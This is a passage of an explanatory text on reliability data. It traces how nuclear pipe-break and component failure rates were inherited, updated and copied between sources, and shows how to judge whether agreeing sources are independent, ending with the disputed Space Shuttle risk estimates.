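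Nyman and colleagues collected more than 600 LOCA entries from about 100 plant studies and concluded that, apart from a few selected studies, the treatment of these accidents had not improved significantly since the mid-1970s. Many analysts had simply adopted older values. Those values might still be correct, but they were of little use for tasks like planning inspections. A companion volume, SKI's *Reliability of Piping System Components*, found that there was by then enough operating experience to produce good data on pipe failures, which gave analysts an alternative to the older values.

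Some of the old figures remained in use at Ringhals 3, a Swedish reactor, for almost another twenty years. In *Development of Feedwater Line & Main Steam Line Break Initiating Event Frequencies*, Olsson, Persson Sunde and Andersson (2014) trace the plant's frequencies for breaks in the feedwater and steam lines to the "I-Book", a 1994 handbook of initiating events at Nordic plants. The I-Book had taken its technical basis for pipe breaks from WASH-1400, so anyone citing the 1994 handbook for these frequencies was relying on knowledge from the early 1970s.

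The plant's owners had already updated the LOCA frequencies with a newer Nordic data book, but that book covered only the two highest safety classes of piping. They kept the old figures only where nobody had yet published a replacement.

### Updating an inherited estimate

An analyst can keep an old estimate and still take account of new experience. Bayesian updating combines the two according to how much evidence each represents. For a failure rate, a convenient version treats the old estimate as if it were *a* failures in *b* years:

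new mean = (*a* + new failures) ÷ (*b* + new years)

The 1975 mean for small breaks is 2.7 × 10⁻³ per year, and the upper end of its range is almost four times the mean. Setting *a* to 0.5 gives about the same spread. Then *b* is 0.5 ÷ 0.0027, or 185 years. The old estimate therefore carries as much weight as observing half a failure in 185 years.

By the end of 2006, boiling-water reactors in the United States had operated for 1,023 reactor-years without a small break. These are years of actual running, whereas the 1975 figure is per calendar year. The NRC assumes that a reactor runs 80% of the time, so the experience amounts to 1,279 calendar years. The update is:

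(0.5 + 0) ÷ (185 + 1,279) = 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ per year

The new mean is an eighth of the old one. Some of the early years may already have influenced the 1975 estimate, so an analyst should not count them twice. Removing 150 years raises the new mean only to 3.8 × 10⁻⁴.

The same experience changes the estimate for large breaks much less. The 1975 mean is ten times lower, so *b* is 1,852 years, and 1,279 more years without a break reduce the mean only from 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. The analyst has updated the number correctly, but more than half the weight still belongs to the 1975 judgement in WASH-1400.

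The calculation can also be used to recognise copying, because years without a failure must lower the mean. For small breaks, 185 such years would have halved it, and American boiling-water reactors had accumulated 710 calendar years by the time of an NRC study in 1999. According to the NRC's later account, the five-plant study of the late 1980s updated the WASH-1400 values this way. Yet that study's small-break figure for Peach Bottom, a boiling-water reactor, is still 2.7 × 10⁻³ in the Swedish tables, so the updating did not change that number.

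*Rates of Initiating Events at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (NUREG/CR-5750, 1999) updated the small-break value to 4 × 10⁻⁴. This was a justified reuse of WASH-1400 because the study stated what it had inherited and what it had added. For larger breaks, it replaced the 1975 values with a new estimate, the observed rate of leaks multiplied by the chance that a leaking pipe would break. It took that chance to be 2.5 divided by the pipe's diameter in millimetres (2.5% for a 100 mm pipe), with a minimum of 1% for the largest pipes.

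This replaced a guess about breaks with a count of leaks, but the formula was meant for cracks caused by fatigue and leaves out pipes that break without leaking first. In 1986 an 18-inch feedwater pipe at the Surry plant in Virginia ruptured after flowing water had thinned its wall.

### Asking twelve experts

The NRC needed better figures because it was considering relaxing one of its rules. The rule requires emergency cooling systems to cope with a complete break of the largest pipe in the cooling circuit, and the staff wanted to treat breaks above a certain size less strictly if they were rare enough. No medium or large break had ever happened, so the staff could not work out how rare they were by counting past breaks. Tregoning, Abramson and Scott (2008) therefore gathered specialists' estimates through a set procedure called expert elicitation, and the NRC published the results as *Estimating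 Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process*.

After a trial run with its own staff, the NRC drew up a pool of 55 candidates, approached 25 and chose 12 for the panel. They came from manufacturers, laboratories, consultancies and European regulatory bodies, and each had at least 25 years of relevant experience. At the first meeting the panel practised giving numerical estimates, discussed common biases and agreed on some base cases, such as a particular pipe with a known kind of cracking. Four members calculated break frequencies for the piping cases, some from operating records and others from fracture mechanics.

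Each expert chose a base case as a starting point and judged how much more or less likely a break was in another part of the plant. For each comparison, they gave a middle value and two bounds, with a 5% chance that the true value was above the upper bound and a 5% chance that it was below the lower one. They explained their answers in separate day-long interviews, revised them at home, and could change them again after a final meeting. The NRC then widened the ranges of the most confident experts, because people who give such estimates tend to be too sure of them.

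The experts largely agreed on what could go wrong, but their estimates sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude. The NRC combined the estimates using the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* estimates. Estimates of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³ have a geometric mean of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and an ordinary average of 3 × 10⁻⁴, so one high estimate affects the geometric mean much less than the ordinary average.

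### Which old values were too high

The 2008 results differ for the two main reactor types. A boiling-water reactor makes steam in the reactor vessel. A pressurised-water reactor keeps its cooling water liquid under pressure and makes steam in separate steam generators, where the hot water runs through thousands of thin tubes. The comparison uses the 1975 means. For large breaks, it uses the 2008 category that starts at 7 inches (178 mm), the closest match.

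| Break | Reactor type | 1975 mean per year | 2008 mean per year | The 1975 value was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Boiling-water | 2.7 × 10⁻³ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 times too high |
| Small, without steam generator tubes | Pressurised-water | 2.7 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | about twice too high |
| Medium | Boiling-water | 8.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 7 times too high |
| Medium | Pressurised-water | 8.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ | about right |
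| Large | Boiling-water | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ | nearly 40 times too high |
| Large | Pressurised-water | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | about 170 times too high |

If the panel was right, most of the copied values were too cautious. For large breaks, both 2008 means fall below the bottom of the 1975 range, which supports the Lewis group's complaint that the uncertainty was understated.

An overly cautious figure can misdirect safety spending. WASH-1400 estimated that small breaks were ten times as frequent as large ones. The 2008 figures for pressurised-water reactors put the ratio above 900, even without counting breaks in steam generator tubes. An operator who ranked safety work by the old numbers would spend too much of the budget on the largest pipes.

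The row for medium breaks in pressurised-water reactors shows why a newer figure shouldn't be assumed to be better. The 1999 study had lowered the value to 3 × 10⁻⁵. The 2008 panel raised it about twentyfold, mostly because a form of stress corrosion had begun to crack nickel-alloy welds and nozzles in these reactors. A plant still using the 1975 figure was, by luck, closer to the panel's estimate than one that had adopted the 1999 figure.

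Whether the 1975 figure for large breaks in boiling-water reactors still applies depends on how one averages the experts' estimates. The ordinary average for 2008 is 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ per year, practically the same as in 1975, because one panellist's estimate was very high. Eight experts gave figures for this reactor type, so the average implies that this panellist's estimate was about 2 × 10⁻³ per year. At a steady rate that high, there would be only a 7% chance of seeing no large break in 1,279 years. Experience therefore counts against the estimate but doesn't rule it out. The argument for the ordinary average is that it gives the expected frequency if each of the eight experts is equally likely to be right. The NRC preferred the geometric mean because it is close to the middle of the group.

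The choice between the geometric mean and the ordinary average could affect the cooling rules. The NRC took 10⁻⁵ per year as its starting point for deciding which breaks were rare enough. In a boiling-water reactor, breaks of 7 inches or more are below that frequency with the geometric mean but well above it with the ordinary average. The next size the panel estimated is 18 inches. In NUREG-1829, Tregoning and colleagues declined to recommend one set of figures for every purpose, and the NRC staff considered all the alternatives when they proposed a limit. A later report that quotes only "the NUREG-1829 value" omits the most important detail, which is how the panel's estimates were averaged.

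The date of the document also matters. The 2004 staff paper included the panel's frequencies but marked them as preliminary. Its mean frequency for breaks of 14 inches or more in a pressurised-water reactor was 3.9 × 10⁻⁸. The final report gives 2.0 × 10⁻⁷, about five times as high.

### Equipment, mechanisms and definitions

The pipe-break figures are based on equipment that is a poor match for modern plants. The NRC acknowledges that pipes in other industries were mostly inferior to reactor pipes and differed in material, inspection and operating conditions. External damage, such as from construction machinery, causes most breaks in oil and gas pipelines but is hardly a danger to a pipe inside a reactor building. These differences are a reason to expect the 1975 values to be too high, but they do not show by how much.

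Failure mechanisms can change while the equipment stays the same. Stress corrosion cracking spread through boiling-water reactors from the late 1970s, and the industry took several years to control it with different water chemistry, repairs and better steel. A failure rate estimated before the cracking would have been too low during those years, and one estimated in the middle of them would be too high now.

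The feedwater pipes at Ringhals 3 raise the same problem. The main concern is the kind of wall thinning that caused the rupture at Surry. Olsson and colleagues cite calculations for steam pipes at Kewaunee, an American plant. In those calculations, a programme to control the thinning reduced the rupture frequency by a factor of 90 or 190, depending on the size of the break, and replacing the pipes with resistant steel reduced it by a factor of several thousand. Parts of the Ringhals feedwater system are already made of a resistant steel. A single frequency from the 1970s cannot be right for both those parts and the ordinary carbon steel next to them, so the project set out to calculate separate rates by material, location and mechanism. The calculations were still under way in June 2014.

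Even where the pipes are similar, two estimates may count different kinds of break. The 2008 estimate for small breaks in pressurised-water reactors is 6.6 × 10⁻³ if it includes ruptured steam generator tubes. The 1975 value is less than half that figure, but higher than the 2008 estimate without the tubes. Eight of the nine leaks large enough to count in American pressurised-water reactors by the end of 2006 were in those tubes. Many plant studies analyse tube ruptures separately, so an analyst who uses the larger figure with such a study counts them twice.

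Neither figure includes leaks through valves that stick open, which is how the Three Mile Island reactor lost its coolant in 1979. In the five-plant study, the frequency of a relief valve opening by mistake at the Grand Gulf plant was 0.14 per year, almost 50 times that of a small pipe break.

The 2008 estimates also leave out earthquakes. In the NRC's *White Paper on Continued Applicability of NUREG-1903*, staff repeated an older earthquake study with new ground-shaking data. For uncracked pipes, the calculated failure frequency at the worst of 41 sites was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ per year. This is below the 10⁻⁵ threshold but twice the panel's mean for large breaks in pressurised-water reactors. An analyst who used the panel's figure as the total for such a site would miss most of the risk.

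### Experience since the 2008 estimate

The NRC dropped the proposed change to the cooling rules in 2016 and revived it in 2024, partly to allow more highly enriched fuel. By then the panel's figures, which reflected knowledge from 2004, were twenty years old. The staff concluded that year that the figures were still adequate, and a more detailed check followed.

*Reexamination of NUREG-1829 Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequency Estimates* (Sallaberry, Brust and colleagues, 2025) used two methods. The researchers first recalculated four of the panel's base cases with a newer computer model of crack growth. None of the simulations of the main outlet pipe of a pressurised-water reactor produced a LOCA, so the researchers could give only an upper limit for the frequency there. All the results were within or below the range the panel had worked with.

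They then updated the rates of cracks and leaks with American operating experience from 2005 to mid-2024. For breaks of about 7 inches and larger, the resulting frequencies were at least ten times lower than in 2008. They attribute the fall to better water chemistry, more inspection, treatments that relieve stress in welds, and more resistant materials. If they are right, the 1975 value for large breaks was at least several hundred times too high for today's reactors. The update concentrated on pipes wider than 6 inches, so it is weaker evidence about small and medium breaks.

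Part of this new estimate also comes from older work. To estimate breaks from cracks and leaks, Sallaberry and colleagues needed the probability that a damaged pipe would break, which they calculated by dividing the panel's break frequencies by the earlier rate of cracks and leaks. The tenfold fall is therefore evidence that pipes now crack and leak less often, but the calculation still relies on the panel's 2004 judgement for how often a damaged pipe goes on to break.

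## Testing whether agreeing sources are independent

A reader who doubts a risk figure will often look for a second source and find one that agrees. The data appendix of *Lees' Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, a standard handbook for chemical engineers, warns that agreement between several sets of failure data is not necessarily evidence that the data are valid, because different references often quote the same data. The handbook recommends going back to the original literature. The reader can then count the separate origins of the agreeing figures instead of the documents that contain them.

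### Twenty-one sources in one database

Tomic (1988) did much of this work for nuclear equipment in *Component Reliability Data for Use in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*. For the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Tomic collected about 1,000 records of failure rates for pumps, valves, diesel generators and other components from 21 sources, and noted how far the sources depended on one another. The table summarizes those notes.

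| Sources | Where the figures came from | Overlap with other sources |
|---|---|---|
| WASH-1400 | Military, industrial and nuclear records, combined by judgement | Influenced most later databases |
| Swedish data book; heavy-water reactor data | Their own plants | None |
| Four summaries of American licensee event reports | Incidents that plants must report to the regulator | Separate counts, but other sources reused them |
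| Two in-plant databases; General Electric data; Surry plant study; a study of diesel generators | Records of American plants | Some of the same plants and failures appear in other American sources |
| Studies of the Zion and Oconee plants and of an unnamed older reactor | A generic figure, updated with the plant's own failures | Depend on the generic figure |
| German risk study; Sizewell B safety report | Operating records and published figures | Partial, through WASH-1400 or similar sources |
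| IEEE Standard 500, from an engineers' institute | Plant statistics, published reports and estimates from over 200 experts | Contains several other sources in the table |
| IREP guide (1983); PSA Procedure Guide (1985) | Mainly expert opinion | The 1985 guide used the IREP figures |
| Methodology guide for the NRC's five-plant study | A review of other sources | Depends heavily on the others |

WASH-1400, the 1975 reactor study, had the widest influence. Tomic judged that every source in the collection not based entirely on operating experience depended on WASH-1400 to some extent. The 21 sources draw on roughly seven separate sets of records: those behind WASH-1400, and those from American plants, Swedish plants, German plants, heavy-water reactors, the older reactor and British industry.

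An independent source can still be wrong. The heavy-water data are independent of everything else in the collection, but they reached the IAEA through workshops and assistance missions, and Tomic could not verify them.

Two sources can also depend on each other when neither has copied a number from the other. The 1985 guide drew on a two-day workshop in Washington at which specialists estimated failure rates. For most components their estimates agreed with the IREP guide, and the rest differed by a factor of three or less. This agreement may not be independent confirmation, because Tomic expected that earlier databases had influenced the specialists and that some of the specialists had contributed to those databases. The advice was to use one of the two guides and never mix them.

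Analysts can also count the same failures from different files. A study of the Limerick plant compared General Electric's figures with WASH-1400 and with rates from the event reports, and many of the figures were similar. But General Electric's plants also filed event reports, and the WASH-1400 team had used incidents from 1972, the first year in the event-report summary on pumps. Because the three sources shared some evidence, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement among three independent sources would be.

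### What the spread between sources shows

For the IAEA's *Survey of Ranges of Component Reliability Data* (1989), Tomic plotted the records in about 70 charts and added a database for Soviet-designed reactors. Figures for the same component and kind of failure sometimes differed by a factor of about 100. The survey does not explain the differences, but the entries behind each chart often show what evidence a figure is based on.

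Check valves, which let water flow in only one direction, are a good example. These are some of the figures for a valve that fails to open:

| Source | Probability of failure per demand | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish data book, large valves | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 failure in 3,211 demands |
| German risk study | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | No failures in 1.5 million hours |
| WASH-1400 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | Mixed records and judgement |
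| IREP guide | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | Expert opinion |
| Five-plant methodology guide | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | An earlier study of power failures |
| Database for Soviet-designed reactors | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | Expert opinion and operating experience |
| American event reports | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ | Reported failures |
| Heavy-water reactors, small valves | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 failure in 140 million hours |

(The Swedish figure is the mean of a distribution that describes variation within the valve population, so it differs from 1 ÷ 3,211.)

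The highest figure is 250 times the lowest, but part of that gap comes from a conversion. The heavy-water records gave failures per hour. Tomic converted these to failures per demand by assuming monthly tests and multiplying the hourly rate by 360 hours, half the time between tests. If the plants had tested these valves once a year, the result would be about twelve times higher.

Four sources give exactly 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, which suggests copying but doesn't prove it. The WASH-1400 team rounded the ends of its ranges to the nearest half power of ten, so the first digit was always 1 or 3, and separate estimates can easily land on the same number when rounded that coarsely. WASH-1400 gives 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ as a median, while the other three give it as a mean. With the range that WASH-1400 uses, the mean would be 1.25 × 10⁻⁴. Somebody may have copied the number and changed the label, or rounding may have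 hidden the difference. There is no such doubt about one figure for valves that fail to *close*, because the IAEA entry traces the methodology guide's value of 1.0 × 10⁻³ to the IREP guide.

The plant studies seem to add more support for 1.0 × 10⁻⁴. Zion, Oconee and the older reactor have figures between 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ for valves that fail to open. But Zion and Oconee had seen no such failures. Their analysts began with the event-report rate and adjusted it, so much of the agreement was there from the start. What these plants can contribute independently is their own counts:

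- Zion: no failures in 6,968 demands
- Oconee: no failures in 3,134 demands
- the older reactor: 2 failures in 14,262 demands
- Swedish plants, all valve sizes: 1 failure in 8,683 demands

Together that is 3 failures in 33,047 demands, or 9 × 10⁻⁵, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁴. The much-repeated figure of 10⁻⁴ therefore seems about right. But analysts estimated many of the demands from test schedules, and Tomic could not verify the older reactor's data. Without that reactor, the rate is 5 × 10⁻⁵, from a single failure, and the interval still includes 10⁻⁴.

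The failure counts do not support a single rate for valves that fail to close. The IREP guide, the methodology guide and the database for Soviet-designed reactors all give 1.0 × 10⁻³. But large valves in the Swedish plants failed 11 times in 3,211 demands (3.4 × 10⁻³), while the older reactor had 5 failures in 14,262 demands (3.5 × 10⁻⁴). Chance cannot plausibly explain a tenfold difference between counts of this size. The rate probably varies with the plant or the type of valve, which a reader could not tell from the three identical entries alone.

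A majority of sources can also be misleading. For the probability that a diesel-driven pump fails to start, the IREP guide and the methodology guide both give 1.0 × 10⁻³, and the 1985 guide gives 3.6 × 10⁻⁴. The highest figure, 2.1 × 10⁻², comes from maintenance records of 24 pumps, which failed 9 times in 427 demands. Following the majority would mean rejecting these records, although they are the only source with more than one recorded failure. If the failure probability were 10⁻³, nine failures in 427 demands would almost never happen.

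Different definitions of a pump may account for much of that gap. The event-report rate is 3.0 × 10⁻³ for faults in the pump itself and 3.0 × 10⁻² when it includes "command faults", such as a missing start signal. The figure from the maintenance records includes local switches and control circuits as part of the pump, so it may cover some failures that the lower event-report rate leaves out.

Zion's figure for these pumps, 4.2 × 10⁻³, uses some of the same experience twice. Its analysts started from the event-report rate, which covered one failure and four pumps, two of them Zion's, and then updated it with Zion's own record of one failure in 183 demands. Tomic noted beside the entry that the failure rate was too low.

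### What a repeated report adds

Bayes' rule shows how much difference copying can make. Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. Three reports then support it, each of which is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false.

If the reports are independent, the reader multiplies the odds by three for each of them:

1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/4, or a probability of 87%

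If the second and third reports merely copy the first, they would support the claim whether or not it was true. Each of them therefore multiplies the odds by one:

1/4 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 3/4, or a probability of 43%

The same three documents can make the claim very likely or leave it less likely than not, depending on where their authors got the information. A document that repeats another's figure still deserves some weight if its author checked the original data first, because the check might have exposed a bad figure. The reader needs some record of that check.

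### Errors that all the copies share

If each copying step has an independent chance *e* of altering a figure, the figure survives *n* steps with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

Suppose *e* is 5% and a failure rate goes through four steps before it reaches a widely used handbook. The chance that the handbook has the original figure is 0.95⁴, or 81%. If five safety reports then copy the handbook and agree, their agreement shows only that they copied it accurately. The chance that the handbook is wrong is still 19%, and a sixth matching report would not change this. A reader could reduce the uncertainty by checking the document at the start of the chain.

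Shared mistakes can help reveal a common origin, because two analysts who count failures separately are unlikely to make the same odd error. For example, the 1996 Swedish review misprinted the upper limit for pipe breaks, so if a later report gives the same limit, the figure very probably came from that review. Matching correct figures are less informative, since two careful analysts could both have got them right.

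### One uncertain figure used for several components

A figure copied from report to report looks better supported than it is. An analyst who uses one uncertain figure several times in a calculation can also underestimate the risk.

For example, an accident might happen only if two identical pumps both fail. Each has an estimated failure probability of 0.001, and the analyst multiplies the two to get 10⁻⁶. Both estimates come from the same line in the same handbook, so if the handbook is wrong about one pump, it is wrong about the other. If the true probability is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.0019, which average 0.001, the chance that both pumps fail is either 10⁻⁸ or 3.61 × 10⁻⁶. These average about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, almost twice the analyst's answer, because the higher value raises the average more than the lower value reduces it.

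Engineers call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. For an uncertain probability *p* that applies to both components, the mean chance that both fail is:

E[*p*²] = E[*p*]² + Var(*p*)

E[*p*] is the mean of *p*, and Var(*p*) is its variance, which measures how uncertain *p* is. The product of the two means leaves out the variance.

Failure rates in nuclear studies usually have a lognormal distribution, and analysts describe its width with an error factor, the 95th percentile divided by the median. An error factor of 10 corresponds to σ = ln 10 ÷ 1.645 = 1.40, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of *p*. With a mean of 10⁻³, the results are:

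- two components: (10⁻³)² × e^(σ²) = 7.1 × 10⁻⁶, instead of 10⁻⁶
- three components: (10⁻³)³ × e^(3σ²) = 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, instead of 10⁻⁹

The simple product is about 7 times too low for two components and 360 times too low for three. Adding backup equipment of the same type therefore reduces the calculated risk by much less than simple multiplication would give.

The usual remedy is to run a simulation many times, each time drawing one random value for the failure rate and using it for every component that shares the estimate. *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), a guide from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), recommends this method. In the few sample plant models that EPRI surveyed, the correlation raised the total core damage frequency by less than 10%, because most accident sequences did not depend on several components with the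 same estimate.

The effect can still dominate particular accident sequences. According to EPRI, when sequences involve two correlated components with an error factor of 10, the correlation changes the total risk by less than 10% only if those sequences make up less than about 2% of it. With an error factor of 3, the limit is about 18%. EPRI notes that the correlation can matter a great deal in accidents where two valves rupture together. Using separate data for different groups of valves would reduce the correlation, so studies that use one handbook figure for every valve in the plant are the most affected.

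### Shared ignorance and shared causes

The state-of-knowledge correlation is easy to confuse with common-cause failure. In *Risk Assessment*, Rausand describes common-cause failures as failures with a single shared cause and a coupling factor linking the components. For example, one flood could disable two pumps in the same room, or one maintenance error could damage both.

With the state-of-knowledge correlation, the pumps share only the analyst's uncertainty about how reliable that type of pump is, and have no physical connection. Moving one pump to another room would protect it from the flood but wouldn't change this uncertainty, which more test data would reduce.

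An analyst therefore has to include both effects. If 5% of the failures in the two-pump example disabled both pumps, common causes alone would contribute 0.05 × 10⁻³, or 5 × 10⁻⁵. That is seven times the result with the state-of-knowledge correlation, and EPRI also finds that common causes tend to contribute more than the correlation does.

Participants in a 1988 meeting on reliability data concluded that collected data often do not show dependencies between components. Their report, the IAEA's *Evaluation of Reliability Data Sources* (1989), recommends that databases state clearly which data assume independent failures.

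### Grouping sources before combining them

Gentillon sorted sources in this way for the 1991 handbook of failure rates. The handbook gives priority to counts from individual plants and excludes WASH-1400. It also excludes the event-report summaries, because plants reported inconsistently and the numbers of demands were rough estimates. It generally uses generic sources only where there are fewer than three plant-specific data points or where those points come from fewer than two power stations.

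Duplicates would have distorted the uncertainty as well as the average. Gentillon's software used the differences between sources to estimate how much a failure rate varies, so two figures that happened to be close could produce an error factor that was much too small. The handbook therefore replaces any error factor below 1.3 with 1.5. Two copies of one figure would be the most extreme case of this problem because they do not differ at all.

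Gentillon also excluded some figures that differed greatly from the others without a good explanation. This can catch errors, but only after copied estimates are removed. Otherwise, the only independent count could be excluded because it differs from several copies of one estimate, as might happen to the maintenance records for diesel-driven pumps.

A reader with several agreeing sources can group them as follows:

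1. Write down the origin of each figure, including the plants, years or experts behind it. Where the trail stops, write "unknown".
2. Put all figures with the same origin in one group. If a figure of unknown origin matches a group, provisionally place it there.
3. Separate updated figures into the inherited estimate and the plant's own count. The estimate belongs with its origin, and the count may form a new group.
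4. Check whether different groups include the same plants in the same years, or the same experts.
5. Take one figure from each group, preferably from the document closest to the origin.
6. Make sure that the remaining figures count the same kind of failure. Combine them if they are compatible, and otherwise show the range.

Many sources will still be partly dependent. In the example with three reports, suppose an independent report has a 75% chance of supporting the claim if the claim is true and a 25% chance if it is false, and that the second and third authors each have a 50% chance of copying the first. If the first report supports the claim, each later report has an 87.5% chance of supporting it if the claim is true and a 62.5% chance if it is false. Each later supporting report therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 1.4. The final probability is 60%, compared with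 43% if the later reports are pure copies and 87% if all three are independent.

For numerical estimates of equal quality, a standard formula gives the number of independent sources that *n* correlated ones are worth:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two sources, from 0 for independent sources to 1 for copies. At a correlation of 0.5, three sources are worth 1.5 independent ones, and 21 sources are worth 1.9. The total stays below two no matter how many more the reader adds. One new count from a plant outside the group can therefore be worth more than a dozen more handbooks.

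The reader will rarely know the correlation, but they can calculate the result twice, first as if all the doubtful sources were copies and then as if all were independent. They need to trace the sources further only if the two results lead to different decisions.

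## Recognising an assumption cited as a finding

Even after tracing two agreeing figures to separate origins, a reader has to find out what kind of number each origin contains. One may be a record of accidents and the other a value somebody assumed in order to complete a formula, in which case their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

### Five kinds of origin

| Kind | How the number came about | Example |
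|---|---|---|
| Count | Somebody divided recorded events by the uses or years in which they happened | 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights |
| Calculation | A model combined other figures | The core damage frequency of a new reactor |
| Expert judgement | Specialists gave a figure from their knowledge | The twelve-member panel's pipe-break frequencies |
| Target | Somebody decided how safe a system ought to be | NASA's 1 in 100,000 for a Shuttle booster |
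| Placeholder | A calculation needed a value before it could run | The Stern Review's 0.1% a year for human extinction |

Many figures are mixtures. COVO's unexplained division by ten, for example, turned a count of boiler failures into a judgement about chemical tanks.

Readers can easily mistake a calculated figure for a measured one. The French manufacturer Areva calculated that its EPR reactor would suffer core damage once every 1.6 million years per reactor. By the rule of thumb for zero events, confirming that rate from operating experience would take almost five million reactor-years without core damage. In *Empires built on sand*, Downer and Ramana (2020) argue that governments and economists treat such results as established facts, when they are closer to qualified opinions. They add that catastrophic reactor accidents have been orders of magnitude more frequent than official assessments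 predicted. Those accidents happened in older designs, so they do not directly test the EPR figure.

*Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) describes benchmark exercises in which several teams assessed the same plant from the same source data. Their answers commonly differed by a factor of more than a thousand, and sometimes by a factor of a million. A later report that cites one team's answer does not show this spread.

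Some signs of a mistaken kind are visible in the documents themselves:

- **The number is too small for anyone to have observed.** Rae and colleagues once met a failure probability of 10⁻⁷² for a mechanical containment system. It came from the false assumption that twelve restraining bolts would fail independently, which is the result one gets by giving each bolt a one-in-a-million chance and multiplying.
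- **The result exactly meets a target.** This can be innocent, since designers may stop improving a system once it passes. But an analyst can also adjust uncertain inputs until the answer is acceptable, and the Lewis group saw regulatory influence of this kind in nuclear studies.
- **A condition has disappeared.** An analyst may report a risk of 10⁻⁸ per year *if* the failure rates hold and the model is correct. Rae and colleagues warn that the audience may hear only the 10⁻⁸.
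- **The number first appears in a list of model settings**, next to words such as "assume" or "for illustration", and the original authors try other values for it.
- **Judgement has replaced available data.** If there are records and the figure ignores them, the reader should look for the reason.

### The Space Shuttle's 1 in 100,000

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, when a joint failed in one of its two solid rocket boosters. In March, according to the Los Angeles Times report *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*, NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told two congressional subcommittees that the agency had used engineering judgement, not calculations, to reach a "design objective" of one booster failure in 100,000 uses. He said that NASA had built the boosters to that level. The number was therefore a target, together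 with a judgement that the boosters met it.

NASA had once tried to estimate such risks from failure rates. Silveira recalled that the results for the Apollo missions of the 1960s were "so pessimistic that we threw away the study".

The figure mattered outside NASA because the Shuttle was about to carry plutonium. Two probes, Galileo and Ulysses, each had nearly 50 pounds of it in its electrical generators, and *Challenger* was due to launch Ulysses in May. An article in *Space Solar Power Review* (1989) explains that for such missions, NASA supplied data on the launch vehicle and possible accidents, which the Energy Department used to assess the nuclear risk. The Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel, with members from NASA, the Energy Department and the Pentagon, then gave the White House its own estimate of the odds.

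The panel did not accept NASA's number. Its analysts used the record of 1,903 solid-rocket launches to estimate a risk of 1 in 1,000, a hundred times higher. The panel's Pentagon member testified that they "couldn't stretch the historical data" far enough to match NASA's number. The panel had raised the difference with NASA several times, but the dispute was still unresolved when *Challenger* exploded.

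The public documents for Galileo assumed the Shuttle was reliable without showing that anyone disagreed. The draft environmental statement, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Nuclear Cargo Seen Risky for Shuttle Flights*, said the plutonium risk should be small because of the "high reliability inherent in the design" of the Shuttle and the plutonium's protective casing. It put the odds against injuries from plutonium at 10,000 to one even if an accident happened during launch. The chance of such injuries would then be one in a billion per launch if the chance of an accident were 1 in 100,000, but one in ten million if it were the panel's 1 in 1,000.

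The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission on the accident, collected several more estimates. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he noted that if the risk were 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

| Who gave the estimate | What fails | Estimate per flight or use | Stated basis |
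|---|---|---|---|
| NASA management | A booster | 1 in 100,000 | Design objective |
| Interagency panel | A booster | 1 in 1,000 | 1,903 launches |
| Range safety officer | A solid rocket | 1 in 25 | 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights |
| NASA management | The main engines | 1 in 100,000 | None given |
| The engines' manufacturer | The main engines | 1 in 10,000 | None given |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | The main engines | 1 in 300 | None given |
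| Independent consultant | The main engines | 1 or 2 in 100 | None given |
| NASA management | The whole Shuttle | 1 in 100,000 | Engineering judgement |

Management's three entries cannot all be estimates. If the boosters and the main engines each fail once in 100,000 flights, the whole Shuttle must fail at least about twice that often, even without counting the rest of the vehicle. A number that is the same for the parts and the whole looks like a standard that somebody set for each.

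Feynman found a similar confusion in a NASA document from February 1985 that supplied Shuttle data for the plutonium safety analysis. It argued that because the Shuttle carried people, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability *was* close to 1 or *ought* to be. The document also called for engineering judgement over numerical probabilities, but then cited the historically high rate of success, which is itself a statistical argument.

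The people certifying the Shuttle's engines had also changed what counted as a failure. Under the aviation authority's rules, a crack in a turbine blade is a failure. Engineers had found many cracked blades in the engines, but the certifiers came to count only blades that broke completely. By that definition, no engine had yet failed. Feynman accepted that cracks might grow slowly enough for this to be safe, but asked how well anyone knew that they did.

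Counting past failures also involved judgement. The range safety officer's 1 in 25 included the first flights of new designs, so Feynman suggested 1 in 50 for mature rockets and thought that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. A committee of the National Academies also took 1 in 50 for a mature motor, or 1 in 25 for the Shuttle's two motors together. It then compared the Shuttle with those earlier rockets, treating the second sealing ring in its joints as a reason for a lower probability and the shape of its insulation as a reason for a higher one. The panel's 1 in 1,000 would imply only about two failures in 1,903 launches, so its analysts must have counted different rockets or a narrower kind of failure, or else adjusted the result.

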